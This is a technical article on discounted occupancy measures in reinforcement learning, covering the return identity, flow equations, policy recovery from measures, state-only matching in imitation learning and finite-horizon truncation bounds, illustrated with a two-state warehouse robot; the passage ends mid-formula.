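# Occupancy measures and equivalent behaviour in reinforcement learning

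## What does an occupancy measure record, and why does it fix the expected return?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that studies agents acting over many steps to gain reward. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and the surroundings change to a new state. The agent picks its actions using a rule called a policy. Engineers usually judge a policy by its expected return, the average total reward with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

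The discounted occupancy measure of a policy is a table that records, for each pair of a state and an action, how often the agent is in that state and takes that action, with later occasions counting for less. The table omits the order of events, but it determines the expected return under every reward function, so two policies with the same table always have the same expected return. Operations researchers worked out the idea between the 1960s and the 1990s, largely to solve planning problems by linear programming. It later became a foundation of imitation learning, in which a learner tries to reproduce an expert's behaviour, and of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries to infer a reward function that would explain that behaviour.

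### Decision processes and policies

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for the next state s′ after action a in state s, a start distribution μ(s), a reward function r(s,a), and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Each run continues without end, and its return is r(s_0,a_0) + γ r(s_1,a_1) + γ² r(s_2,a_2) + …, where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now.

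A warehouse robot has two states, dock and floor, and two actions, stay and move. Staying leaves it where it is. Moving from the dock always takes it to the floor. Moving from the floor takes it to the dock one time in four and otherwise leaves it on the floor, because something usually blocks the aisle. The robot starts at the dock. The discount factor is γ = 0.5, which is much lower than practitioners use but keeps the arithmetic short.

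A stationary policy chooses actions using only the current state, so the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s is the same at every step. In our example, the robot stays with probability 0.6 and moves with probability 0.4 at the dock, and stays with probability 0.2 and moves with probability 0.8 on the floor. A policy with memory may also depend on the time step, earlier events, or a random choice made at the start. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) defines a simple case, the mixed policy, in which the agent randomly draws one of several stationary policies at the start and follows only that one. Policies with memory are common in practice, and *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) lists ensembles of policies and policies updated online among the examples.

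Any policy, together with the process, determines a single probability distribution over infinite sequences of states and actions, called the trajectory distribution. RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, derives this from the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, a standard result in probability theory. The occupancy measure summarises the trajectory distribution, so it is defined for policies with memory as well as stationary ones.

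### Counting visits at a discount

Let p_t(s,a) be the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t exactly. These per-step distributions, one for each t, are the raw material. The occupancy measure is their weighted average:

d(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t p_t(s,a), with t running over 0, 1, 2, …

The series 1 + γ + γ² + … sums to 1/(1−γ), so the weights (1−γ)γ^t sum to 1 and d is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. Summing d(s,a) over the actions gives the state occupancy d(s).

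The robot is at the dock at step 0, where it stays with probability 0.6 and moves with probability 0.4. It is therefore at the dock at step 1 with probability 0.6. It can be at the dock at step 2 either by staying there again (0.6 × 0.6) or by coming back from the floor (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.25), for a total probability of 0.44. Multiplying each state's probability by the policy's action probabilities gives the rows below.

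| Step t | Weight | dock, stay | dock, move | floor, stay | floor, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.360 | 0.240 | 0.080 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.264 | 0.176 | 0.112 | 0.448 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.226 | 0.150 | 0.125 | 0.499 |
| all steps: d(s,a) | 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The state occupancies are d(dock) = 0.75 and d(floor) = 0.25. They differ from long-run frequencies: as t grows, the probability of finding the robot at the dock settles at one third, but d(dock) is higher because half of the weight falls on step 0. With γ = 0.9 the same policy has d(dock) of about 0.44, and with γ = 0.99 about 0.34. *Lecture 3* of an EPFL course (Cevher, 2025) shows the same effect in pictures of a grid of states, where the trace of the start distribution fades as the discount factor rises. An occupancy measure thus depends on the start distribution,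 the transitions and the discount factor as well as on the policy, so comparing two policies by their measures assumes that the other three are the same.

There are two versions of the definition. Cevher includes the factor 1−γ, as do Milosevic and Scherf (2025) in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, and d can then be read directly as a probability. RL Theory and Syed and colleagues leave the factor out, so the entries of their measure add up to 1/(1−γ). Each entry in that version is the expected discounted number of visits to a state-action pair. For the robot at the dock, the entries for both actions add up to 1.5. Multiplying this version by 1−γ gives the first, and the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents both for the state occupancy. The choice makes no substantive difference, but a constant carried over from one convention to the other will be wrong by a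 factor of 1−γ.

Suppose that the episode stops with probability 1−γ after each step. The probability that it continues t times and then stops is γ^t(1−γ), which is the weight of p_t in the definition. So d(s,a) is the probability that (s,a) is the last state and action before the stop. If someone tosses a fair coin after each of the robot's steps and switches the robot off at the first tails, then in one run out of five its last action is an attempt to leave the floor. Milosevic and Scherf describe this as marginalisation, where the time step follows a geometric distribution and averaging over it gives the occupancy measure.

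This reading also gives a way to sample from the occupancy measure. *Distances for Markov chains from sample streams* (2025) uses it for processes without actions. The method draws a geometric stopping time, simulates up to that time, and keeps only the last pair of consecutive states. The same paper notes that practitioners often skip this and use every state along a trajectory as a sample, which ignores the discount. For the robot, doing this with long trajectories would give an estimate near one third for the dock instead of 0.75, and more data would not reduce the error.

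If steps are numbered from 0, the average stopping step is γ/(1−γ), and the average number of steps taken, including the first, is 1/(1−γ). *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (2022) counts from step 1, so its distribution covers only future states, not the agent's state at step 0.

### From the measure to the return

Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π from the given start distribution. The following steps connect it to the measure.

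J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t) ]

= Σ_t γ^t Σ_{s,a} p_t(s,a) r(s,a)

= Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) Σ_t γ^t p_t(s,a)

= Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) r(s,a) / (1−γ)

The second line takes the expectation one step at a time. The third groups the terms from all time steps by state-action pair, and the last applies the definition of d. The expected return is therefore the average reward under the occupancy measure, multiplied by 1/(1−γ). In the stopping picture, this is the average reward at the last step before the stop, multiplied by the average number of steps.

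Two of these steps involve an infinite sum and need justification. Let R_max be the largest absolute value a reward can take. The discounted sum of any number of terms is then at most R_max/(1−γ) in absolute value. This fixed bound lets us move the expectation inside the infinite sum by the dominated convergence theorem, which both Cevher and RL Theory use. The same bound makes the sum converge absolutely, meaning that it stays finite even if every term is replaced by its absolute value, so we can regroup the terms by pairs without changing the total.

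The argument fails without discounting. Let γ = 1 and suppose an agent alternates forever between a state with reward 1 and a state with reward −1. The running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and does not converge, while grouping the rewards by state gives infinity minus infinity. The rewards don't have to be bounded, however. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2019) extends the identity to continuous states and to rewards with no upper limit, such as those in models of consumption and investment. It replaces the constant bound with a bounding function of the state. The discounted sum of this function from step n onward must approach zero as n grows, uniformly over all policies.

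If the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step on the floor, whatever it does there, the average reward under d is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. Dividing by 0.5 gives an expected return of 0.5. Adding up the discounted rewards step by step gives the same result. The probabilities of being on the floor in the first four steps are 0, 0.4, 0.56 and 0.624. Discounted by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, they sum to 0.418, and the later steps supply the rest. The same d also gives the return for a different reward, without a new simulation or another look at the policy. Suppose the second reward gives 4 for staying on the floor and subtracts 1 for each attempt to move from either state. Its average is 4 × 0.05 − 0.30 − 0.20 = −0.3, so the expected return is −0.6.

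The identity also simplifies the planning objective by expressing expected return as a weighted sum of the entries of d, with the rewards as weights. Expected return is a more complicated function of the policy's action probabilities, because changing behaviour in one state changes how often the agent reaches the others.

### Equal return under one reward, and under all of them

A different policy for the robot stays at the dock with probability 2/3, moves from it with probability 1/3, and always stays when on the floor. Its occupancy measure is 0.50 for staying at the dock, 0.25 for moving from the dock, 0.25 for staying on the floor and 0 for trying to leave the floor. Under the first reward, 1 per step on the floor, its return is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, the same as the original policy's. Under the second reward, its return is (4 × 0.25 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.5, while the original policy, which tries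 to leave the floor on most of its steps there, has a return of −0.6. The returns are equal under the first reward because it depends only on the state, and both policies have a state occupancy of 0.75 at the dock and 0.25 on the floor.

Other reward functions distinguish between policies even less. If every state-action pair has reward 1, all policies have return 1/(1−γ), so equal returns are no evidence that two policies behave alike. The evidence a match provides depends on which differences in behaviour the reward function is sensitive to, so the natural remedy is to require equal returns under all reward functions. Two policies meet this condition exactly when they have the same occupancy measure.

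**Two policies have the same expected return for every reward function if and only if they have the same occupancy measure.**

Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under every reward function, because the policy enters the formula for the return only through d. Conversely, if two policies have the same expected return under every reward function, they have the same occupancy measure. For any pair (s,a), let the reward be 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. The sum in the identity then reduces to one term, and the expected return is d(s,a)/(1−γ). Since the two policies have equal returns under this reward, they have the same entry d(s,a). This holds for every pair, so their occupancy measures are equal.

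The proof uses only one reward function per state-action pair, so four for the robot. Syed and colleagues consider a learner who knows that the true reward is a weighted combination of some known basic rewards but doesn't know the weights. They note that if the basic rewards are these single-pair indicators, a policy's values under them are its occupancy measure. In that case, they add, the learner knows essentially nothing about which policies are better than others. A single indicator reward distinguishes the robot's two policies. A reward of 1 for each attempt to leave the floor gives the first policy an expected return of 0.20/0.5 = 0.4 and the second a return of 0.

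"Every reward function" here means every function of the current state and action. If a reward also depends on the next state, averaging over the next state with the transition probabilities gives an ordinary r(s,a). *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (2026) handles such rewards by defining the measure on sets of triples of state, action and next state. Continuous spaces require sets because a single point usually has probability zero, so the indicator argument then uses rewards that equal 1 on a whole set.

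The theorem does not cover a bonus for the robot's first return to the dock, because whether the robot earns it depends on the past. It also does not cover the spread of returns around their average, which can differ between two policies with the same d.

Some objectives other than expected return also depend only on the occupancy measure d. Milosevic and Scherf study objectives that are nonlinear functions of d, such as its entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its visits. Researchers maximise this entropy to encourage exploration. Two policies with the same occupancy measure score the same on any objective of this type.

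### The flow equations

The entries of an occupancy measure cannot take arbitrary values. An agent can act on the floor only as often as it gets there, and how often it gets there depends on what it does elsewhere. The flow equations, which many authors call the Bellman flow constraints, express this with one equation for each state s′:

d(s′) = (1−γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) d(s,a)

The left side is the total occupancy of s′, summed over all actions. The first term on the right is the contribution of step 0, which is the probability of starting in s′ times that step's weight, 1−γ. The second term is the contribution of later steps, when the process enters s′ from another state or stays there. Each pair (s,a) contributes a share P(s′|s,a) of its occupancy, multiplied by γ because the arrival happens one step after the departure.

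Milosevic and Scherf write out the full derivation, which splits off step 0 and shifts the index of the remaining sum. The probability of being in s′ at step t+1 is Σ_{s,a} p_t(s,a) P(s′|s,a). If we multiply both sides by (1−γ)γ^(t+1) and sum over all t, the left side becomes d(s′) without its step-0 part, and the right side becomes γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) d(s,a). They derive the equations for stationary policies, but the equations also hold for policies with memory because the key step uses only the Markov property of the transitions.

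For the robot's dock, the start contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. All of the 0.45 from staying at the dock remains there, and a quarter of the 0.20 from attempts to leave the floor reaches it, so the inflow is 0.5 × (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.25. The total is 0.75, which matches the table. The floor receives nothing from the start. Its inflow is 0.5 × (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.25, where 0.30 comes from leaving the dock, 0.05 from staying on the floor, and 0.15 from the three quarters of attempts to leave the floor that fail.

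Because the entries must satisfy the equations, determining the measure takes fewer rewards than the indicator proof uses. The robot's measure has four entries and obeys two equations, which leaves two degrees of freedom. The return under the floor reward gives d(floor) = 0.25. The return under the reward for attempts to leave the floor gives 0.20 for that pair, and hence 0.05 for staying there. The dock's equation then gives 0.45 for staying at the dock, which leaves 0.30 for moving. In general, for n states and m actions with known transitions, the returns under n(m − 1) suitably chosen rewards determine the whole measure.

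Occupancy measures first attracted operations researchers because both the return and the flow equations are linear in d. Every non-negative table that satisfies the flow equations is some policy's occupancy measure, so one can find an optimal policy by maximising Σ d(s,a) r(s,a) over these tables and then deriving a policy from the best one. D'Epenoux and Manne published the first linear programs for Markov decision processes in 1960. The version over occupancy measures was standard material by the time of Puterman's 1994 textbook, which Syed and colleagues cite for it.

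Borkar (1988) studied the geometry of the set of achievable measures for processes with countably many states. Altman's *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* (1994) did the same for constrained problems, in which a controller must maximise one expected return while keeping others above fixed levels. Admission control in a queueing network is a typical case. The occupancy measure suits such problems because all the returns can be computed from one table, and each constraint adds one linear inequality on the table's entries.

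## When must two policies with the same occupancy measure choose the same actions?

Any two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return. If both policies are stationary, they must also choose each action with the same probability in every state they can reach.

**Let two stationary policies act in the same decision process, from the same start distribution and with the same discount factor. If their occupancy measures are equal, they visit the same states, and in each visited state they take every action with the same probability.**

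The visited states are those with positive state occupancy, d(s) > 0. In the remaining states the two policies can differ in any way.

### Reading the policy off the measure

Write p_t(s) for the probability of being in state s at step t. A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities at every step, so p_t(s,a) = p_t(s) π(a|s). The factor π(a|s) does not depend on t and comes out of the discounted sum:

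d(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t p_t(s) π(a|s) = d(s) π(a|s)

In a visited state d(s) is not zero, and dividing by it gives

π(a|s) = d(s,a) / d(s)

The right side depends only on the occupancy measure, because d(s) is the sum of d(s,a) over the actions. Two stationary policies with the same measure therefore visit the same states and choose each action in those states with the same probability, which proves the theorem. For the warehouse robot, the entries at the dock are 0.45 and 0.30, and dividing them by their sum, 0.75, gives the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. On the floor, 0.05/0.25 and 0.20/0.25 give 0.2 and 0.8.

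The proof uses stationarity only to factor π(a|s) out of the sum over time. If a policy with memory changes its action probabilities in a state over time, the ratio is a weighted average of those probabilities, and different policies can have the same average.

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) prove the theorem by contradiction in *Matching Multiple Experts*. If only one policy visits s, it takes some action there with positive probability. Its occupancy measure is then positive for that state-action pair while the other policy's is zero, which contradicts the assumption that the measures are equal. If both policies visit s but give some action different probabilities, they must have different values of d(s), because the products d(s)π(a|s) are equal. The policy with the larger d(s) must then give every action it can take there a smaller probability than the other policy does, so its probabilities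 add up to less than 1, which is impossible.

The last step has a small gap. An action that neither policy ever takes has probability zero under both, so its probability is equal, not smaller. The conclusion still holds because some action has positive probability, which keeps the total below 1. The direct proof avoids this argument by starting from the fact that equal measures have equal sums over actions, so the values of d(s) cannot differ. It also gives the formula that turns the solution of a linear program into a policy.

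### From one measure to whole trajectories

Agreement in the visited states has consequences well beyond the occupancy measure itself. Assume that γ is greater than 0. Every step then has positive weight in d, so the visited states are exactly those that the agent has some chance of reaching at some step. (With γ = 0 only step 0 counts. Two robot policies that agree at the dock and differ on the floor then have the same measure, though they soon behave differently.)

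Take two stationary policies with equal measures and compare the probabilities of finite histories, meaning sequences s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, … up to some state s_t. A history that consists only of the start state has probability μ(s_0) under both. Suppose that both policies give equal probabilities to all histories ending at step t, and extend such a history by one action and one state:

- If the history has probability zero, so does every extension of it, under both policies.
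- If it has positive probability, it ends in a visited state. There the policies choose the next action with equal probabilities, and the environment draws the next state from the same P(s′|s,a).

Histories ending at step t+1 therefore also have equal probabilities under both policies, and by induction so do finite histories of every length. By the uniqueness part of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, the probabilities of finite histories determine the distribution over infinite ones. So the two policies have the same trajectory distribution.

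It follows that the two policies have the same distribution p_t at every step and the same distribution of returns. Their returns therefore have the same variance as well as the same mean, and the same chance of falling below any given threshold. Even a bonus for the first time the robot comes back to the dock has the same expected value under both. Policies with memory can have the same occupancy measure and differ in all of these respects.

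It also follows that two stationary policies with the same occupancy measure at one discount factor γ between 0 and 1 have the same measure at every such γ. This is because changing γ changes only the weights in an average of the same per-step distributions. Given the robot's measure at γ = 0.5 and the transition probabilities, we can recover the policy by division and then solve the flow equations for any other γ. The dock's occupancy is (1 − 0.8γ)/(1 − 0.4γ).

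These conclusions require the two occupancy measures to be exactly equal. With γ = 0.5, a state that the agent cannot reach before step 50 has an occupancy of at most 0.5^50, or about 10^−15. Two policies could act in opposite ways in that state, and the difference between their occupancy measures would be too small for most measurements to detect.

### States that the policy never visits

If the robot always stays at the dock, the entry for staying at the dock is 1 and the other three are 0. The formula gives 0/0 on the floor, so any probability of moving from the floor is consistent with the measure. A policy that would always try to leave the floor and one that would stay there forever produce the same trajectory, with the robot staying at the dock at every step. Their behaviour would differ only if something else put the robot on the floor, such as a worker carrying it there or a new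 start distribution.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) state in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* that a stationary policy has a given occupancy measure d if and only if it equals d(s,a)/d(s) wherever d(s) is not zero. Elsewhere it may be any policy. The number of policies that fit one measure grows quickly with the number of unvisited states. With 20 unvisited states and two actions in each, more than a million policies have the same measure and differ only in which action they would always take in those states.

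Wu and colleagues study a leader who adds rewards to influence a follower, such as a network defender who sets out decoys for an attacker. Both players' payoffs are linear functions of the follower's occupancy measure, so the follower's choices in unvisited states affect neither payoff. Leaving those choices unspecified is harmless for this kind of optimisation, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what an agent would do in a state it has not entered.

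### Continuous states

If the state is a real number, such as a temperature, every individual state may have zero occupancy. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) shows that this happens under every policy in atomless processes, where neither the start distribution nor any transition puts positive probability on any individual state. Dividing by d(s) is then impossible at every state, and a theorem about states with positive occupancy would apply to none of them.

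The remedy is to compare sets of states. Laroche and colleagues fix an action and measure its occupancy in each set of states. A set with zero state occupancy also has zero occupancy together with the action, so the Radon-Nikodym theorem gives a density, which is the continuous counterpart of the ratio d(s,a)/d(s). For a stationary policy φ, Feinberg and colleagues write the occupancy of a set of states B together with a set of actions D as the integral of φ(D|s) over B, weighted by state occupancy.

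A density is unique only up to a set of measure zero, so two policies with the same occupancy measure need only agree in almost every visited state, meaning that the set of states where they differ has zero state occupancy. Two heating controllers that differ only at exactly 20 degrees have the same occupancy measure if the temperature has no positive probability of being exactly 20. If the process starts at exactly 20 degrees half of the time, their occupancy measures differ. When γ > 0, a set with zero occupancy has probability zero at each step. These probabilities sum to zero over all steps, so the agent almost surely never enters a state where the policies disagree.

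### Do policies and measures correspond one to one?

The one-to-one correspondence that many authors state between policies and occupancy measures holds only for policies that visit every state. Dividing an occupancy measure's value at each state-action pair by its total for that state gives a policy with the same measure. But if a policy never visits some state, its measure is zero there, so the division cannot recover how the policy would act in that state.

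Syed and colleagues prove that a measure always survives the conversion to a policy and back. Let d be a non-negative table that satisfies the flow equations, and let π be the policy that division gives. The measure x of this policy must satisfy one equation for each pair:

x(s,a) = π(a|s) [ (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′) ]

The table d satisfies these equations because the flow equations make the bracket equal to d(s), and π(a|s) d(s) = d(s,a). It is the only solution, because the difference between two solutions would have to equal γ times its own image under one step of the process. A step only moves amounts from pair to pair and cannot increase their total absolute size, so the difference would be at most γ times as large as itself, and must be zero. Syed and colleagues express this last point as the strict diagonal dominance of a matrix. The proof also covers states with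 d(s) = 0, which they do not discuss, because the bracket is zero there and both sides of the equation are therefore zero for any choice of π(a|s).

Recovering a policy from its occupancy measure requires a further condition. Puterman's textbook, whose Theorem 6.9.1 is the usual reference for the correspondence, assumes this condition by giving every state a strictly positive weight in the linear programs in that part of the book. These weights act as the start distribution μ, so the flow equations give d(s) ≥ (1−γ) μ(s) > 0 for every state. Every policy therefore visits every state, and stationary policies correspond one to one with occupancy measures.

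Two policies that always stay when the robot is at the dock have the same occupancy measure if the robot always starts there, even if they act differently on the floor. Their measures differ if the robot instead starts on the floor one time in a hundred. The policy that also stays when on the floor then has an entry of 0.01 for staying there, while the policy that always tries to leave has an entry of 0 for staying and 0.008 for trying to leave.

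Stationary policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one exactly when every stationary policy visits every state with more than one available action. Giving every state a positive starting probability guarantees this, but it isn't necessary, because sufficiently random transitions can ensure it even from a single start state.

Papers often quote the theorem without the condition. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues, 2024) restates it as a bijection between stationary policies and measures, although the paper's start distribution may give some states zero weight. The robot that stays at the dock is a counterexample to the lemma as worded. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) restates the theorem correctly. It divides only where the occupancy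 is positive, lets the policy be arbitrary elsewhere, and concludes only that converting a measure to a policy and back returns the same measure.

The loose wording does not invalidate the main result of the 2024 paper. The proof averages several occupancy measures and converts the average into a policy, which is always possible. A later step uses proportional entries to conclude that two policies are identical, which does not follow in unvisited states. But the step is meant to show that the two policies have equal returns, and this follows from their equal measures.

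Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* that if two policies have the same occupancy measure, "they must be the same", citing Sutton and Barto's textbook. They attach no conditions, and their state and action spaces are continuous. The claim needs three qualifications. Both policies must be stationary, because policies with memory can have the same occupancy measure but behave differently. The conclusion holds only in visited states, unless the start distribution or the transitions guarantee that every policy visits every state. In a continuous space, the policies can also differ on a set of zero occupancy.

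The paper's reformulation of its problem doesn't need the strong claim either. It applies a risk measure, such as the average of the worst few per cent of rewards, to the distribution of rewards under the occupancy measure. Policies with the same occupancy measure therefore get the same score, even if the policies differ. However, an agent with the right occupancy measure need not act correctly in situations it has never met, though a reader who took the sentence literally could conclude that it will.

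### Matching the states alone

Some imitation methods match only the state occupancy d(s) and leave out the actions. Matching d(s) does not guarantee that two policies choose the same actions, and it guarantees equal returns only when the reward depends on the state alone.

Policies with the same state occupancy can choose different actions, most simply when actions have no effect on the state. Suppose a commuter decides each morning whether to take an umbrella, and the weather alternates between rain and dry regardless of the decision. Every policy then has the same probability of rain on each day, and so the same state occupancy at every discount factor. If one commuter takes the umbrella exactly when it rains and another exactly when it is dry, and the reward is 1 for matching the choice to the weather and −1 otherwise, their returns are 1/(1−γ) and −1/(1−γ). This is the largest gap possible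 with rewards between −1 and 1.

Actions that do affect the state narrow the possibilities but need not remove them. Let p be the probability that the warehouse robot moves when at the dock, and q the probability that it moves when on the floor. At γ = 0.5, the flow equations give a state occupancy of 0.75 at the dock and 0.25 on the floor whenever

p = 1/3 + q/12

This line includes the original policy (p = 0.4, q = 0.8), the policy that never tries to leave the floor (p = 1/3, q = 0), and infinitely many others with q between 0 and 1. Matching the state occupancy thus removes one of the two degrees of freedom. In general, a stationary policy with n states and m actions has n(m−1) free probabilities, and the state occupancy imposes at most n−1 independent equations on them.

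Two policies with the same state occupancy at one discount factor can have different state occupancies at another, whereas a match in the full occupancy measure carries over to other discount factors. At γ = 0.9, the original policy has a state occupancy of about 0.44 at the dock, and the policy that never tries to leave the floor has 0.25. With a reward of 1 for every step on the floor, their returns are equal at γ = 0.5, but at γ = 0.9 the original policy's return is about 5.6 and the other's is about 7.5.

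Bergerault and colleagues construct a Markov game in which the loss from matching states alone is almost as large as possible. A Markov game is a decision process in which several players act at once and the next state depends on their joint action. This one has three states and two players, each with actions a_1 and a_2. Both players receive the same reward, which is −1 whenever their actions differ. The process starts in each state with probability 1/3, so every policy visits every state and the loss cannot be due to unvisited states.

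The experts both play a_1 in every state. Their state occupancy is 1/3 for each state, and their expected return is (2/3)/(1−γ). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own policy, because a player who switches to a_2 makes the actions differ and incurs the worst reward in the game. Now let a learned policy have the first player always choose a_1 and the second always a_2. The transitions are such that the state occupancy is again 1/3 for each state. But the actions differ at every step, so the expected return is −1/(1−γ). The difference is

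(2/3)/(1−γ) − (−1)/(1−γ) = (5/3)/(1−γ)

With γ = 0.9, the experts' return is about 6.7 and the learned policy's is −10. The gap is 16.7, out of a maximum of 20 for rewards between −1 and 1. The second player could close it alone by switching back to a_1, so the learned policy is far from an equilibrium even though its state occupancy matches the experts' exactly. The problem is visible in the full occupancy measures. The experts' measure is entirely on the joint action (a_1, a_1) and the learned policy's is entirely on (a_1, a_2), so the L1 distance between them, the sum of the absolute differences, is 2, the largest possible value.

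Bergerault and colleagues observe that matching the full measure exactly means matching the state occupancy exactly and copying the expert's action probabilities in the states the expert visits. For stationary policies, copying the action probabilities is enough. If a learner starts where the expert starts and acts as the expert does in every state the expert visits, then by the induction over histories it has the same trajectory distribution and therefore the same state occupancy.

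## How does agreement over finite horizons become equality over an infinite one?

An occupancy measure is a sum over infinitely many steps, but an observer can only establish that two policies behave alike up to some last step. Discounting limits how much the later steps can contribute. The truncation-horizon argument uses this to cut the sum at a step H, the truncation horizon, and bound the contribution from that step onward by a quantity that shrinks to zero as H grows. If two policies agree up to every horizon, their occupancy measures must therefore be equal.

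### Cutting the sum at step H

Split the definition of the occupancy measure into two sums:

d(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_{t<H} γ^t p_t(s,a) + (1−γ) Σ_{t≥H} γ^t p_t(s,a)

The first sum, the truncated part, covers steps 0 to H−1. The second is the tail. Each p_t adds up to 1 over all state-action pairs, so the entries of the tail add up to

(1−γ)(γ^H + γ^(H+1) + γ^(H+2) + …) = (1−γ) γ^H / (1−γ) = γ^H

and those of the truncated part add up to 1 − γ^H. If the episode stops with probability 1−γ after each step, γ^H is the probability that it is still running at step H. These totals are the same for every policy, with or without memory, and in every environment.

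For the warehouse robot with γ = 0.5 and H = 4, the first four rows of the table give a truncated part of 0.437 for staying at the dock, 0.291 for moving from it, 0.042 for staying on the floor and 0.167 for trying to leave the floor. These total 0.9375, which is less than 1 by 0.5^4, or 0.0625.

A simulation produces only the truncated part of the occupancy measure. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, divide this part by 1 − γ^H so that its entries add up to 1 again. For the robot, this gives 0.466, 0.311, 0.045 and 0.178, which is an L1 distance of 0.054 from the true measure. Rescaling amounts to assuming the missing steps are like the early ones. If they are completely different, the error can reach 2γ^H, which is 0.125 here.

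Now take two policies with measures d and d′, and suppose that they have the same p_t at every step before H. Their truncated parts are identical and cancel, so d − d′ is the difference between the two tails. Each tail is a non-negative table with total γ^H, so the absolute differences between them add up to at most γ^H + γ^H:

‖d − d′‖₁ ≤ 2γ^H

The returns follow the same pattern. Rewards before step H have the same expectation under both policies. Under either policy, the discounted rewards from step H onward add up to at most γ^H R_max/(1−γ) in absolute value. Therefore

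|J(π) − J(π′)| ≤ 2γ^H R_max/(1−γ)

If the truncated parts are not identical but lie within an L1 distance δ of each other, the triangle inequality adds this error to the first bound:

‖d − d′‖₁ ≤ δ + 2γ^H

Comparing the policies step by step gives a bound on δ. If p_t and p′_t are within ε of each other at every step before H, then δ is at most (1−γ^H)ε, because the truncated part weights these steps by a total of 1−γ^H. *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) similarly bounds the Wasserstein distance between two occupancy measures by the discounted average of the distances between their per-step distributions. The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far probability has to move as well as how much of it, so the tail contributes at most γ^H times the greatest distance between any two state-action pairs. If these distances are unbounded, agreement before step H gives no bound without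 a further assumption about how far the agent can travel.

### From a bound to an equality

Suppose two policies have the same p_t at every step before H, for every choice of H. Then the L1 distance between their occupancy measures d and d′ is at most 2γ^H for every H. The distance does not depend on H, and 2γ^H falls below any positive number as H grows, so the distance must be zero and d = d′.

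When the per-step distributions agree exactly at every step, a shorter proof is that the two infinite sums have the same terms. The truncation argument can also prove equality when the agreement at each horizon is only approximate. Let δ_H be the distance between the truncated parts at horizon H. If δ_H tends to zero as H grows, so does the bound δ_H + 2γ^H on the distance between the full measures. The measures are then equal, even if the truncated parts differ at every horizon.

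The order of the quantifiers matters. The same pair of policies must agree before step H for every H. If the pair could depend on H, the assumption would hold in almost any environment and would not imply equality.

One robot policy always stays at the dock. Another stays there for steps 0 to H−1, moves to the floor at step H, and then stays on the floor for good. The two policies have the same per-step distributions before step H and share no state-action pairs afterwards. The first policy's occupancy measure is 1 for staying at the dock. The second's is 1−γ^H for staying at the dock, (1−γ)γ^H for moving from it and γ^(H+1) for staying on the floor. The L1 distance between the two measures is therefore 2γ^H. If staying at the dock earns R_max and everything else earns −R_max, the returns differ by 2γ^H R_max/(1−γ). So neither bound can be improved, and agreement up to one fixed horizon,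 however long, shows only that the measures are close. The second policy depends on H, and no choice of H makes it agree with the first at every horizon.

### How long the horizon has to be

To bring the measures within ε of each other, we need 2γ^H ≤ ε. To bring the returns within ε, we need 2γ^H R_max/(1−γ) ≤ ε. Taking logarithms gives

H ≥ ln(2/ε) / ln(1/γ) for the measures

H ≥ ln(2R_max/(ε(1−γ))) / ln(1/γ) for the returns

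With ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, the smallest whole numbers that satisfy these conditions are:

| Discount factor γ | Steps for the measures | Steps for the returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 73 |
| 0.99 | 528 | 986 |
| 0.999 | 5,296 | 12,200 |

The returns need more steps than the measures do because they add up rewards over an average of 1/(1−γ) steps, which magnifies any difference between the measures. At γ = 0.99, halving ε adds only 69 steps to the horizon. Adding another 9 to the discount factor, for example by going from 0.99 to 0.999, multiplies the horizon by more than ten.

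At γ = 0.99, two policies that agree for 986 steps have returns within 0.01 of each other, even if one of them takes the worst possible action at every later step, because the discounted return gives so little weight to late steps. A tester who cares about what a machine does after step 986 therefore can't rely on the returns being close.

An early version of the formula in learning theory is the ε-horizon time of Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They show that a policy's truncated return is within ε of its full return after

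(1/(1−γ)) ln(R_max/(ε(1−γ)))

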